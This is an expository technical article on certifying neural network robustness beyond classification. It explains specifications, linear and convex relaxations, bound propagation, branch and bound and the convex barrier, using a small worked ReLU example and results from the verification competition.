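# Certifying neural network robustness beyond classification: convex relaxations and Lipschitz bounds

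## What is certified and how a task becomes a specification

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region, including those nobody tested. Such a proof is called a certificate. Much of the field developed around image classifiers and one property, robustness, which means that a small change to the image does not change the predicted label. Networks also estimate distances, forecast a machine's next state and issue steering commands. In these tasks the output is one or more numbers, so there is no label to keep unchanged.

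Testing alone cannot prove that a network is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, points out that damaging perturbations are easy to compute deliberately but rarely occur by chance. A network can therefore pass many tests and still fail on an input very close to one of the tested inputs. One route to a proof replaces the network with a convex relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that every true input-output pair satisfies, so whatever follows from the constraints also holds for the network. Another uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Both routes start from a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to prove.

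### Networks, input sets and reachable sets

A feedforward network is a stack of layers without loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies an activation function to the result, usually one entry at a time. The output is the input of the next layer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as the triple of W, b and the activation function, and a network as a sequence of layers in which each layer's output size matches the next layer's input size.

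A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron is always either on or off. When the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. But different inputs switch on different neurons, which makes the network harder to analyze.

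A certificate applies to a set of inputs, X, over which the property must hold. Usually X contains every input within a distance ε of a given input x0, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change in any single coordinate, so X is a box in which every pixel of an image can change by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so X is a ball, and a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes in the others. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, illustrates the two regions in the plane as a square and a circle.

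The reachable set f(X) is the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in X. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) frames verification as checking whether the network is safe, meaning that f(X) lies entirely inside a set of acceptable outputs. This is difficult because f(X) is generally not convex and is very hard to compute exactly.

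### A network small enough to check by hand

For a tiny network one can work the reachable set out on paper. Take

f(x) = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), on the box −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1.

It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output that adds the two results. The numbers that enter the activations, the pre-activation values, are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Over the box each of them can be positive or negative, which leaves four cases:

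- With both neurons on, f(x) = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- With only the neuron for x1 + x2 on, f(x) = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
- With only the neuron for x1 − x2 on, f(x) = x1 − x2, at most 2 because x2 is at least −1.
- With both neurons off, f(x) = 0.

So f never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. A sum of ReLUs is never negative, and f equals 0 at (−1, 0). Since f is continuous and the box is connected, f takes every value in between. The reachable set is therefore exactly [0, 2].

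Two properties of this network make useful test cases for a verifier:

- f(x) ≤ 2.5 for every x in the box;
- f(x) ≥ 2·x1 for every x in the box.

The upper limit of 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5. The inequality f(x) ≥ 2·x1 holds because relu(z) ≥ z for every z, and summing this over the two neurons gives f(x) ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. This inequality has no margin, since the two sides are equal wherever both neurons are on. Even the exact output range, [0, 2], is not enough to prove it, because at x1 = 1 the property requires an output of at least 2 and the range allows 0. A method that proves it has to keep track of which output goes with which input.

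### Why exact verification is hard, and what an over-approximation can prove

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For any one pattern, verification is a linear program (optimising a linear function under linear constraints), which fast algorithms can solve. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach about 10³⁰ with 100 neurons. Many patterns never occur over a small input set, and a good verifier skips most of the rest, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

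One reason is that finding an input in X that violates a given specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed violation is quick to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time would make every other problem in the class NP solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and closed gaps in the proof. The original proof guessed a violating input and checked it, but did not show that a violating input with a short enough description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is on or off and use a linear program to find the input. The difficulty therefore lies in the on-off states, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of such neurons stays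 below a fixed limit. Without that limit, it remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Verification is also hard when the network outputs a number instead of a class. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies a simple regression specification for ReLU networks that are only four neurons wide, with one input between 0 and 1 and one output. Deciding whether |f(x)| stays at or below a tolerance τ on the whole interval is coNP-complete, even for τ = 1/8. (NP covers the search for a violation, and coNP covers proofs that none exists.) *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks that run in a loop, with each output fed back as the next input. Approximating the lowest value such a network reaches, to within a fixed error below 1/4, is NP-hard when the number of rounds is small enough to write out as a tally, and undecidable when the number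 of rounds has no limit.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or produces a counterexample, an input in X that breaks it. Practitioners rank soundness first. The field's annual contest gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown" or a time-out, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

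A sound verifier can give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain f(X). If this set lies inside the acceptable region, then so does f(X), and the proof is as valid as an exact one. If part of the set lies outside, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those outputs. For example, if a method encloses the output of the example network in [0, 2.4], the upper bound is 0.4 too high but still proves f(x) ≤ 2.5. A method that returns [0, 3] can't prove this property, even though it is true.

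Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, also applies the terms "sound" and "complete" to the constraints that represent a network. Constraints are sound if they allow every behaviour of the network and complete if they allow no others. A convex relaxation is sound but usually incomplete, and so is a verifier that relies on it.

The precision lost to a relaxation is hard to bound in advance, and a relaxation that is tight on one network can be too loose to be useful on another. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, for classifiers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is always at least some constant fraction of the true one, unless P = NP.

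### The general form

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write a specification as a real-valued function F of the input and the output, together with the requirement

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

A positive value of F is a violation, so verification means checking whether the maximum of F(x, f(x)) over X is at most zero. An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on that maximum. A task that needs several inequalities has a function F for each, and the verifier must prove that each function is at most zero over X. For the example network, the two functions are F = f(x) − 2.5 and F = 2·x1 − f(x).

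The same function can also be used to falsify the property. A search starts at a point in X and repeatedly steps uphill along the gradient of F, projecting back onto X whenever a step leaves it. If the search reaches a point where F is above zero, the property is false. If it does not, the property remains undecided, because F(x, f(x)) can have many local maxima and the search may end at a low one.

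An unchanged class label fits this form easily. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let i* be the class it predicts at x0. The label stays the same over X if

fᵢ(x) − fᵢ*(x) ≤ 0 for every other class i.

With ten classes this makes nine inequalities, each linear in the scores. Each constrains a function of the form F = cᵀy + d, where y is the output, c a fixed vector and d a fixed number. Here c has a 1 for class i, a −1 for class i* and zeros elsewhere, and d is 0. According to Qin and colleagues, most verification work before theirs assumed this linear form. An algorithm that bounds a linear function of the output works the same way whether the output is a list of class scores or a temperature, so many of the methods built for classifiers apply to other tasks without change.

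Shared tools also mostly use linear specifications. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, as expressing a property through linear constraints on input and output variables. These constraints describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. They can be combined with "and" and "or", so one file can cover several input boxes or a robustness property that fails if the network predicts any other class.

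### Five kinds of task

**A regression output within a tolerance.** Suppose a network predicts a single number and a perturbation should not move the prediction by more than τ. Two linear inequalities express this:

f(x) − f(x0) − τ ≤ 0 and f(x0) − f(x) − τ ≤ 0.

The value f(x0) is a constant, computed by running the network once. The two inequalities guarantee stability. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier's certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct, and a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The same is true of regression, but if the true value y* at x0 is known and f(x0) is off by e, then every certified prediction is within e + τ of y*. One can also replace f(x0) with y* in the inequalities and prove accuracy directly, provided the true value is y* over all of X.

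**Controller command limits.** In feedback control, the network receives the state of a machine, or its deviation from a target, and outputs a command u. If the actuator accepts commands between u_min and u_max, the specification is u − u_max ≤ 0 and u_min − u ≤ 0 for each command. The input set defines the situations in which the specification must hold. Albarghouthi gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network that Katz and colleagues studied. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. The network picks the action with the lowest score, so a low score for doing nothing means no needless manoeuvre. Proving that the aircraft stays safe over the next minute requires a model of the aircraft as well as limits on each command.

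**A physical law that links input to output.** Qin and colleagues consider a network that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum. The state consists of a horizontal position w, a height h and an angular velocity ω, and the energy of a pendulum with mass m and length l is

E(w, h, ω) = m·g·h + ½·m·l²·ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction only removes energy, so the prediction (w′, h′, ω′) should satisfy E(w′, h′, ω′) − E(w, h, ω) ≤ 0 for every state in X. Like f(x) ≥ 2·x1, this ties the output to the input, and no fixed interval for the output could express it. It also contains the squares of ω and ω′, which takes it out of the linear form. Fazlyab and colleagues allow specifications of just this type: any finite list of inequalities that are quadratic in the input and output together.

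**The final error of a pipeline.** Often a network's output matters only for its effect on a later step. Qin and colleagues consider an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. Reading a 3 as a 4 changes the total by one, reading a 1 as a 7 changes it by six, and errors in opposite directions cancel. They want to limit the expected absolute error of the total. Computing it means multiplying the absolute error from each combination of labels the network could assign to the N images by that combination's probability, then adding the results. With ten possible digits per image, this calculation has 10ᴺ terms, and F depends on N runs of the network at once.

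The probabilities come from the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so F is no longer linear in the scores. A related specification shows how a little algebra can tame this. Let dⱼ measure how bad it is to predict label j when the true label is i, with a hamster taken for a mouse costing less than a hamster taken for a lorry, and require the expected cost to stay below ε. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, turns the requirement into

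Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

Removing the division leaves a weighted sum of exponentials of single scores, which is far easier to enclose in a convex set.

**A property of two inputs at once.** Some requirements compare two runs of the same network. In Albarghouthi's example, a model's predicted house price should not go down when floor area goes up. This property, monotonicity, requires f(x′) − f(x) ≤ 0 for any two inputs with x ≥ x′. We can put it in the general form by treating two copies of the network as one larger network with input (x, x′) and output (f(x), f(x′)). F is then linear again, but the larger network has twice as many neurons. The example network is monotone in x1, since raising x1 never lowers either pre-activation value. It is not monotone in x2, because it computes |x2| at x1 = 0. Raising x2 from −1 to 0 there lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the points (0, −1) and (0,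 0) form a counterexample.

Bollig's specification language covers such comparisons in general. It can express fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision) and the equivalence of two networks, such as a large one and its smaller replacement. For ReLU networks and linear conditions, he shows that an algorithm can always decide whether a property in this language holds, but he does not claim that the algorithm is fast.

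A limit on output change also compares two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

This is the Lipschitz condition. The smallest L that satisfies it is the Lipschitz constant, which is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is a smaller region. The condition is stronger than a tolerance around one x0 because it must hold around every point in X. A single proof therefore shows that, for every nominal input in X, a perturbation of size ε that stays inside X moves the output by at most L·ε.

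### Choosing the input set and the tolerance

Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Only someone who knows collision-avoidance systems can supply numbers like the aircraft thresholds above, and even a specialist may miss a corner case. A verifier accepts any specification it can parse, so if the specification is badly chosen, the proof can be valid without establishing the property the user needs.

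The shape of X should match how the inputs vary. A box suits independent errors, such as those from sensors that each have their own stated accuracy, and its sides can differ in length. An ellipsoid suits errors that are correlated or have a limit on their combined size. A polytope, the region defined by a set of linear inequalities, suits inputs that satisfy linear relations, such as the condition x ≥ x′ in the monotonicity property. Fazlyab and colleagues give quadratic descriptions for all of these and for zonotopes, the images of cubes under linear maps. An ellipsoid requires a single quadratic inequality, and a box requires one per coordinate.

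When a network has many inputs, certified radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the corners of the resulting box lie at an ℓ2 distance of √784·ε = 28ε from the centre. A certificate for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 therefore covers a box of half-width only about 0.0036.

A convenient shape can also include inputs that cannot occur. A pendulum's weight stays on a circle around the pivot, but most points in a box in w and h lie off that circle. The network was not trained on those states and may well break the energy law there. A verifier can then find a genuine counterexample to the specification as written that has no bearing on any real pendulum. Albarghouthi similarly argues that requiring two image classifiers to agree on all inputs is unrealistic, because most combinations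 of pixels are noise, and he restricts the comparison to neighbourhoods of actual images.

A property that holds on X holds on every subset of X, and enlarging X can never lower the maximum of F. A small ε is therefore easier to certify, but the result may not be very informative. The defensible approach is to set ε from the disturbance the system will actually meet, such as sensor noise or the rounding of a compressed image, and then check whether a proof exists at that size. The largest ε that a tool can handle is a fair measure of the tool or the network, but not of safety in use.

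The tolerance τ is the biggest difference between regression and classification. A classifier has a decision margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and its label flips exactly when that gap closes. A regression output has no such threshold, so someone must choose how much change is too much. For the example network with x0 = (0, 0), the prediction is 0, and on a box of half-width ε around that point, the output ranges over [0, 2ε]. The weights don't determine whether a change of 2ε is harmless. With x0 = (−0.5, 0), the output does not change until ε exceeds 0.25, so the effect of a given ε depends on x0. Every network passes if τ is large enough, but only a network that is constant over X passes if τ = 0.

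So τ has to come from the application, for example from the braking distance that a wrong range estimate uses up or the dose error that a patient can tolerate. The two inequalities can have different limits, since overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it. A relative tolerance, such as 5 per cent of the nominal prediction, adds no work for the verifier because f(x0) is a constant, but it shrinks to almost nothing where f(x0) is close to zero, as it is at the centre of the example box.

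Finally, a regression tolerance must be stated with its unit, because multiplying the output by ten also multiplies its deviations and its Lipschitz constant by ten. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves every label unchanged. Engineers commonly train a network on standardised targets, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If distances have a standard deviation of 20 metres, a tolerance of half a metre becomes 0.025 at the network's output, and a certificate with τ = 0.5 in those units would permit an error of 10 metres. When a network outputs both a steering angle in radians and a speed in metres per second, a single norm over the two combines quantities with no common unit, and the larger numbers dominate the result. Using a separate inequality for each output, with its own τ, avoids this and keeps the specification linear.

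## Bounding the output with linear relaxations

An incomplete verifier needs an upper bound on F(x, f(x)) over the input set X. In a ReLU network, this bound is hard to compute only because of the unstable neurons, whose inputs can be either positive or negative over X. The other neurons are always on or always off, so they are already linear. The methods in this section replace each unstable neuron with a few linear inequalities that every true pair of input and output satisfies.

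### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If each input of a layer lies within a distance r of a central value c, the pre-activation values lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives limits on the layer's output, which are the input limits for the next layer.

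In the earlier example network, f(x) = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both pre-activation values range over [−2, 2], so each neuron outputs a value in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds f within [0, 4], although its true maximum is 2. The limits on each neuron are exact, and the error comes from adding them. The first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval arithmetic adds these maxima as if they occurred at the same input.

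Intervals therefore cannot prove f(x) ≤ 2.5 or f(x) ≥ 2·x1, and no fixed output range can prove the second. In a deep network the error compounds because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Let z be the pre-activation value of an unstable neuron, y = relu(z) its output, and l < 0 < u its pre-activation bounds. Plotted as y against z, the true pairs form a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to the origin and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

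y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to Ehlers. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the constraints allow anything up to −ul/(u − l). Tighter pre-activation bounds l and u reduce this height. If the tightened l is at least 0, the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation.

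We get a linear program by keeping the equations z = Wy + b between layers, replacing each unstable neuron with a triangle, and maximising a linear F. Because this over-approximates the network's possible outputs, the program's maximum is never below the true maximum.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each neuron satisfies y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

f(x) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

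The linear program attains this value, for instance, at x = (1, 0) with both outputs at 1.5, although the real neurons each output 1 there. The bound is lower than 4 because both neurons now depend on the same x2, which cancels, but it still doesn't prove f(x) ≤ 2.5.

The other property follows from adding y ≥ z over the two neurons, which gives f(x) ≥ 2·x1, as in the proof by hand. The triangle's lower edges coincide with the ReLU and only its upper edge is loose, so in a network with one hidden layer the linear program adds no error on a neuron whose output F pushes down.

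An exact version needs one extra variable per unstable neuron, a, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. A mixed-integer solver, which handles variables restricted to whole numbers, can therefore verify small networks completely, but the computation needed may grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves exactly the triangle.

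Even the plain linear program takes a lot of computation for a large network, mainly because of the pre-activation bounds. Getting the tightest bounds this relaxation can give requires solving two more linear programs for each neuron, layer by layer, and a practical network can have millions of neurons.

### Backward bound propagation

Bound propagation does without a solver. It keeps one linear upper limit and one linear lower limit per neuron, which reduces the calculation to substitution. For an unstable ReLU, the upper limit is the top edge of the triangle. The lower limit is a line y ≥ αz, with a slope α anywhere from 0 to 1. To bound a linear F from above:

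1. Look at the coefficient of each neuron's output in F. If it is positive, replace the output with its upper line; if it is negative, use the lower line.
2. The result is linear in this layer's pre-activation values. Substitute z = Wy + b to make it linear in the previous layer's outputs, and collect the coefficients.
3. Repeat until only the input remains. This gives F(x, f(x)) ≤ aᵀx + k for every x in X, with a fixed vector a and a fixed number k.
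4. Maximise the right-hand side over X. For a box of half-width ε around x0, the maximum is aᵀx0 + k + ε·‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a takes its place.

The same procedure computes the pre-activation bounds, starting from each neuron in turn and taking the layers in order. Salman and colleagues give its running time as quadratic in the number of layers.

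Several well-known methods differ mainly in their choice of α. Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose a slope for each neuron from its pre-activation bounds, to fit the ReLU more closely. α-CROWN optimises the slopes using the gradient of the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimisation stops.

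The choice matters even in the example. For F = 2·x1 − f(x), the coefficient of each neuron's output is −1, so the lower lines apply:

F ≤ 2·x1 − α₁(x1 + x2) − α₂(x1 − x2).

The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 2 − 2·min(α₁, α₂). Making each lower line parallel to its upper line sets both slopes to ½ and gives a bound of 1, which is too loose to complete the proof. Setting both slopes to 1 gives a bound of 0, which completes it. Minimising the area between the lower line and the ReLU doesn't single out these slopes, because with l = −2 and u = 2 the area is the same for every slope. Gradient descent on the bound reaches them, since the bound falls steadily as both slopes rise.

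The right slope also depends on the property. To prove f(x) ≥ 0 we need slopes of 0, because slopes of 1 give only f(x) ≥ 2·x1, which is as low as −2 on the box. The linear program keeps both lower edges, so it doesn't need to choose a slope. Bound propagation keeps only one, which loosens its bounds, but optimising the slopes recovers much of the lost tightness, and the arithmetic runs well on graphics processors.

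### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting an unstable ReLU creates an "on" case, where z ≥ 0 and y = z, and an "off" case, where z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Neither case needs a triangle for that neuron. In the example, splitting the neuron for x1 + x2 first gives:

| Case | Upper limit on f(x) | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
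| First neuron off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First neuron on | 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 3 |
| First on, second on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

The first split proves f(x) ≤ 2.5 in the off case but leaves the on case at 3, so the overall bound is still 3. Splitting the second neuron within the on case finishes the proof and lowers the bound to exactly 2. The search ends with three cases instead of all four on-off patterns. The reduction is small here, but in a large network closing one case can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

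Bound propagation has to use the condition that defines each case, or a split can make a bound worse. Before any split, slopes of 0 prove f(x) ≥ 0. In the on case, the first neuron's output is x1 + x2, and the minimum of that expression over the whole box is −2. But inside this case x1 + x2 is never negative, so we can subtract β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound:

f(x) ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

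Setting β = 1 restores f(x) ≥ 0. β-CROWN applies this idea by adding the split conditions to bound propagation through multipliers such as β, which it optimises along with the slopes.

Splitting the input set can also tighten the bound, because smaller boxes have tighter pre-activation bounds. Cutting the example box at x1 = 0 lowers the triangle bound to 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x2 = 0 gives exactly 2.5 on each quarter, which is just enough. On the quarter where both inputs are positive, the first neuron is stable. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, since halving the range of each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes.

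For a ReLU network, neuron splitting is complete, because no relaxation is needed once every neuron's state is fixed. The running time depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first and how soon it can discard cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to the leading tool. It removes the parts of a case that are already proved and tightens the bounds on the rest. Its developers report that it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one control problem.

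### Adding the output function to the network

The auto_LiRPA library applies bound propagation to general computation graphs, not just simple chains of layers, so one result can feed several later operations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists convolutions, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers among the supported structures, and sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions among the supported operations. Each operation needs an upper and a lower linear bound over its range of inputs. Where two paths through the graph meet, the backward pass adds their coefficients.

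A verifier can therefore treat a task's output function as extra layers of the network. Salman and colleagues treat a nonlinear specification F(x, f(x)) as another nonlinear layer, which their framework handles without changes. The verifier then bounds F directly.

For F = 2·x1 − f(x), a skip connection carries x1 past the hidden layer, and the last layer subtracts f(x). With slopes of 1, the two neurons together contribute −2·x1 on the backward pass, which cancels the 2·x1 from the skip connection. Bounding f before comparing it with 2·x1 would lose this cancellation.

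Curved functions need lines of their own. The pendulum's energy contains the square of its angular velocity ω. If ω lies in [l, u], then for any t in that range

2tω − t² ≤ ω² ≤ (l + u)ω − lu.

The upper bound on ω² over [l, u] is the chord between the end points, and the lower bound is the tangent at t. For ω between 1 and 3, the chord is 4ω − 3, which gives 5 at ω = 2, where ω² is 4. The chord's largest error is (u − l)²/4, so halving the range cuts it to a quarter. As with the slope α, every value of t gives a sound bound, and an optimiser can search for the best one. A chord and a tangent are also enough to bound the exponentials in the softmax cost specification.

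GenBaB extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, such as the square, which has no on and off states to branch on. It splits the function's input range into parts and bounds the function on each part with separate lines.

Two of the competition's benchmarks have output functions of this kind built into the network. In ml4acopf, a ReLU network predicts how to run a power grid, and further layers compute how far the prediction violates the physical and operating limits. Those layers contain squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. The property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. In LinearizeNN, a controller's command must stay within a band around a linear function of the input, so the benchmark adds a skip connection and a linear layer to the network.

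Both teams chose this design because the competition's file format could not express their properties directly. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the organisers introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. This should reduce the need for such rewriting, though a verifier still has to relax the same functions.

### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how much of the gap better lines, slopes and pre-activation bounds can close without branching. They considered every method that relaxes one nonlinear layer at a time over the box of its pre-activation bounds. For a ReLU layer, the best such relaxation is a triangle for each unstable neuron, so no method in the class can beat the triangle linear program with the tightest pre-activation bounds that such relaxations can produce. Interval propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and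 DeepPoly belong to this class.

Their theorems also show that using a Lagrangian dual does not tighten the bound. A Lagrangian dual replaces constraints with penalties and searches for the penalty weights that give the best bound. Under mild conditions, the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the linear program. More surprisingly, so does the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLU equations. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations.

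The example network shows the barrier on a small scale. Its pre-activation bounds of [−2, 2] are exact, so no method in this class can prove an upper bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. The argument doesn't depend on labels, so it applies to both classification and regression. In classification, the gap leaves some images that these methods can't certify, while in regression it raises the smallest tolerance they can prove.

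To test whether the barrier matters in practice, the team solved the linear programs for every neuron of several image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years across all experiments. For one architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the table below shows the percentage of MNIST test images that are misclassified or open to attack within ε in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack gives a lower limit on this percentage, and the certificates give upper limits. The mixed-integer solver had up to an hour per problem and did not always finish, so some of its results are ranges.

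| Training | ε | Gradient attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best linear program | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the ordinary network, the fast bound fails to certify 35 per cent of images and the best linear program fails on 26 per cent. The mixed-integer solver fails on at most 13.5 per cent, so it certifies about 13 images in every 100 that no relaxation in the class can. This gap is about 27 in 100 for the network trained on attacked images, and it almost disappears for a network trained using the relaxation.

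A second experiment measured the largest certified radius around ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks that had not been trained for certification, this radius was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the nearest counterexample. The comparison with the mixed-integer solver is better evidence because it isolates images known to be robust, but it covers only small networks.

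### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxing neurons one at a time, not to convex relaxations in general. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Optimizing over the convex hull of all the network's true behaviours would therefore give exact answers for every linear specification. Salman and colleagues note that with two or more hidden layers, this hull is strictly smaller than the region the layer-by-layer constraints allow. But exact verification is NP-hard, so nobody expects a compact description of the hull that works for every network.

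Part of the hull can be enough. One approach relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so that the constraints refer to the individual inputs instead of only to z. In the example, the first neuron satisfies

relu(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2,

because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. In the same way, relu(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives f(x) ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any branching. The triangle's upper edge, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, and averaging discards the information that the proof needs. The drawback is cost. The number of these inequalities can double with each additional input to the neuron, so practical methods generate only those that the current solution violates.

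A relaxation over several neurons limits which outputs can occur together. In the example, the two pre-activation values always lie in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which excludes the corner (2, 2) of the box of pre-activation bounds. On the diamond, y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which no inequality about a single neuron implies. Semidefinite relaxations also capture interactions between neurons in the same layer, and they can be tighter or looser than the triangle program.

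The inequality y1 + y2 ≤ 2 is also a cutting plane, because every true behaviour satisfies it and it removes the false solution with both outputs at 1.5. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation. BICCOS, a related method, derives them from the branching. Once the verifier has closed a case with a particular combination of on and off states, it can add an inequality that excludes this combination from the rest of the search.

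Branching also overcomes the barrier, because each case has fewer unstable neurons and often tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues suggested combining branching with convex relaxation to split unstable neurons strategically, and the strongest verifiers now do this.

The looseness of a relaxation depends on both the function and how the weights encode it. For example, writing the linear function t as relu(t) − relu(−t) introduces two unstable neurons when t ranges between −1 and 1. The triangle constraints then allow an output of 0.5 at t = 0, where the true value is 0. Relusplitter, a benchmark generator, uses this effect to make a network's properties harder to verify. It rewrites the network so that some stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same.

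### What current verifiers can do

The 2026 competition ranked thirteen tools on 24 benchmarks in its main track. Every benchmark was worth up to 100 points. The top five were:

| Tool | Score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | Bound propagation with branch and bound and cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | A mixture, including bound propagation with optimised slopes and branching |
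| PyRAT | 1813.6 | Zonotopes with branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | Clause learning, as in logic solvers, with relaxed bounds |
| NNV | 1149.5 | Reachable sets, computed layer by layer |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it finished less than 3 per cent behind the winner. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound framework.

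α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. That success rate says little about difficult networks, because nearly a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Reliability varied more than the ranking suggests. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

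SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes because it never splits a case. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, and the best tools proved all of them. On a set of digit and colour-image classifiers with short time limits, it proved 21, and the best tools proved 25. The CIFAR-100 benchmark gives an unfair comparison because its designers had removed every problem that plain CROWN could solve. SuperSimple proved nothing there, and α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties.

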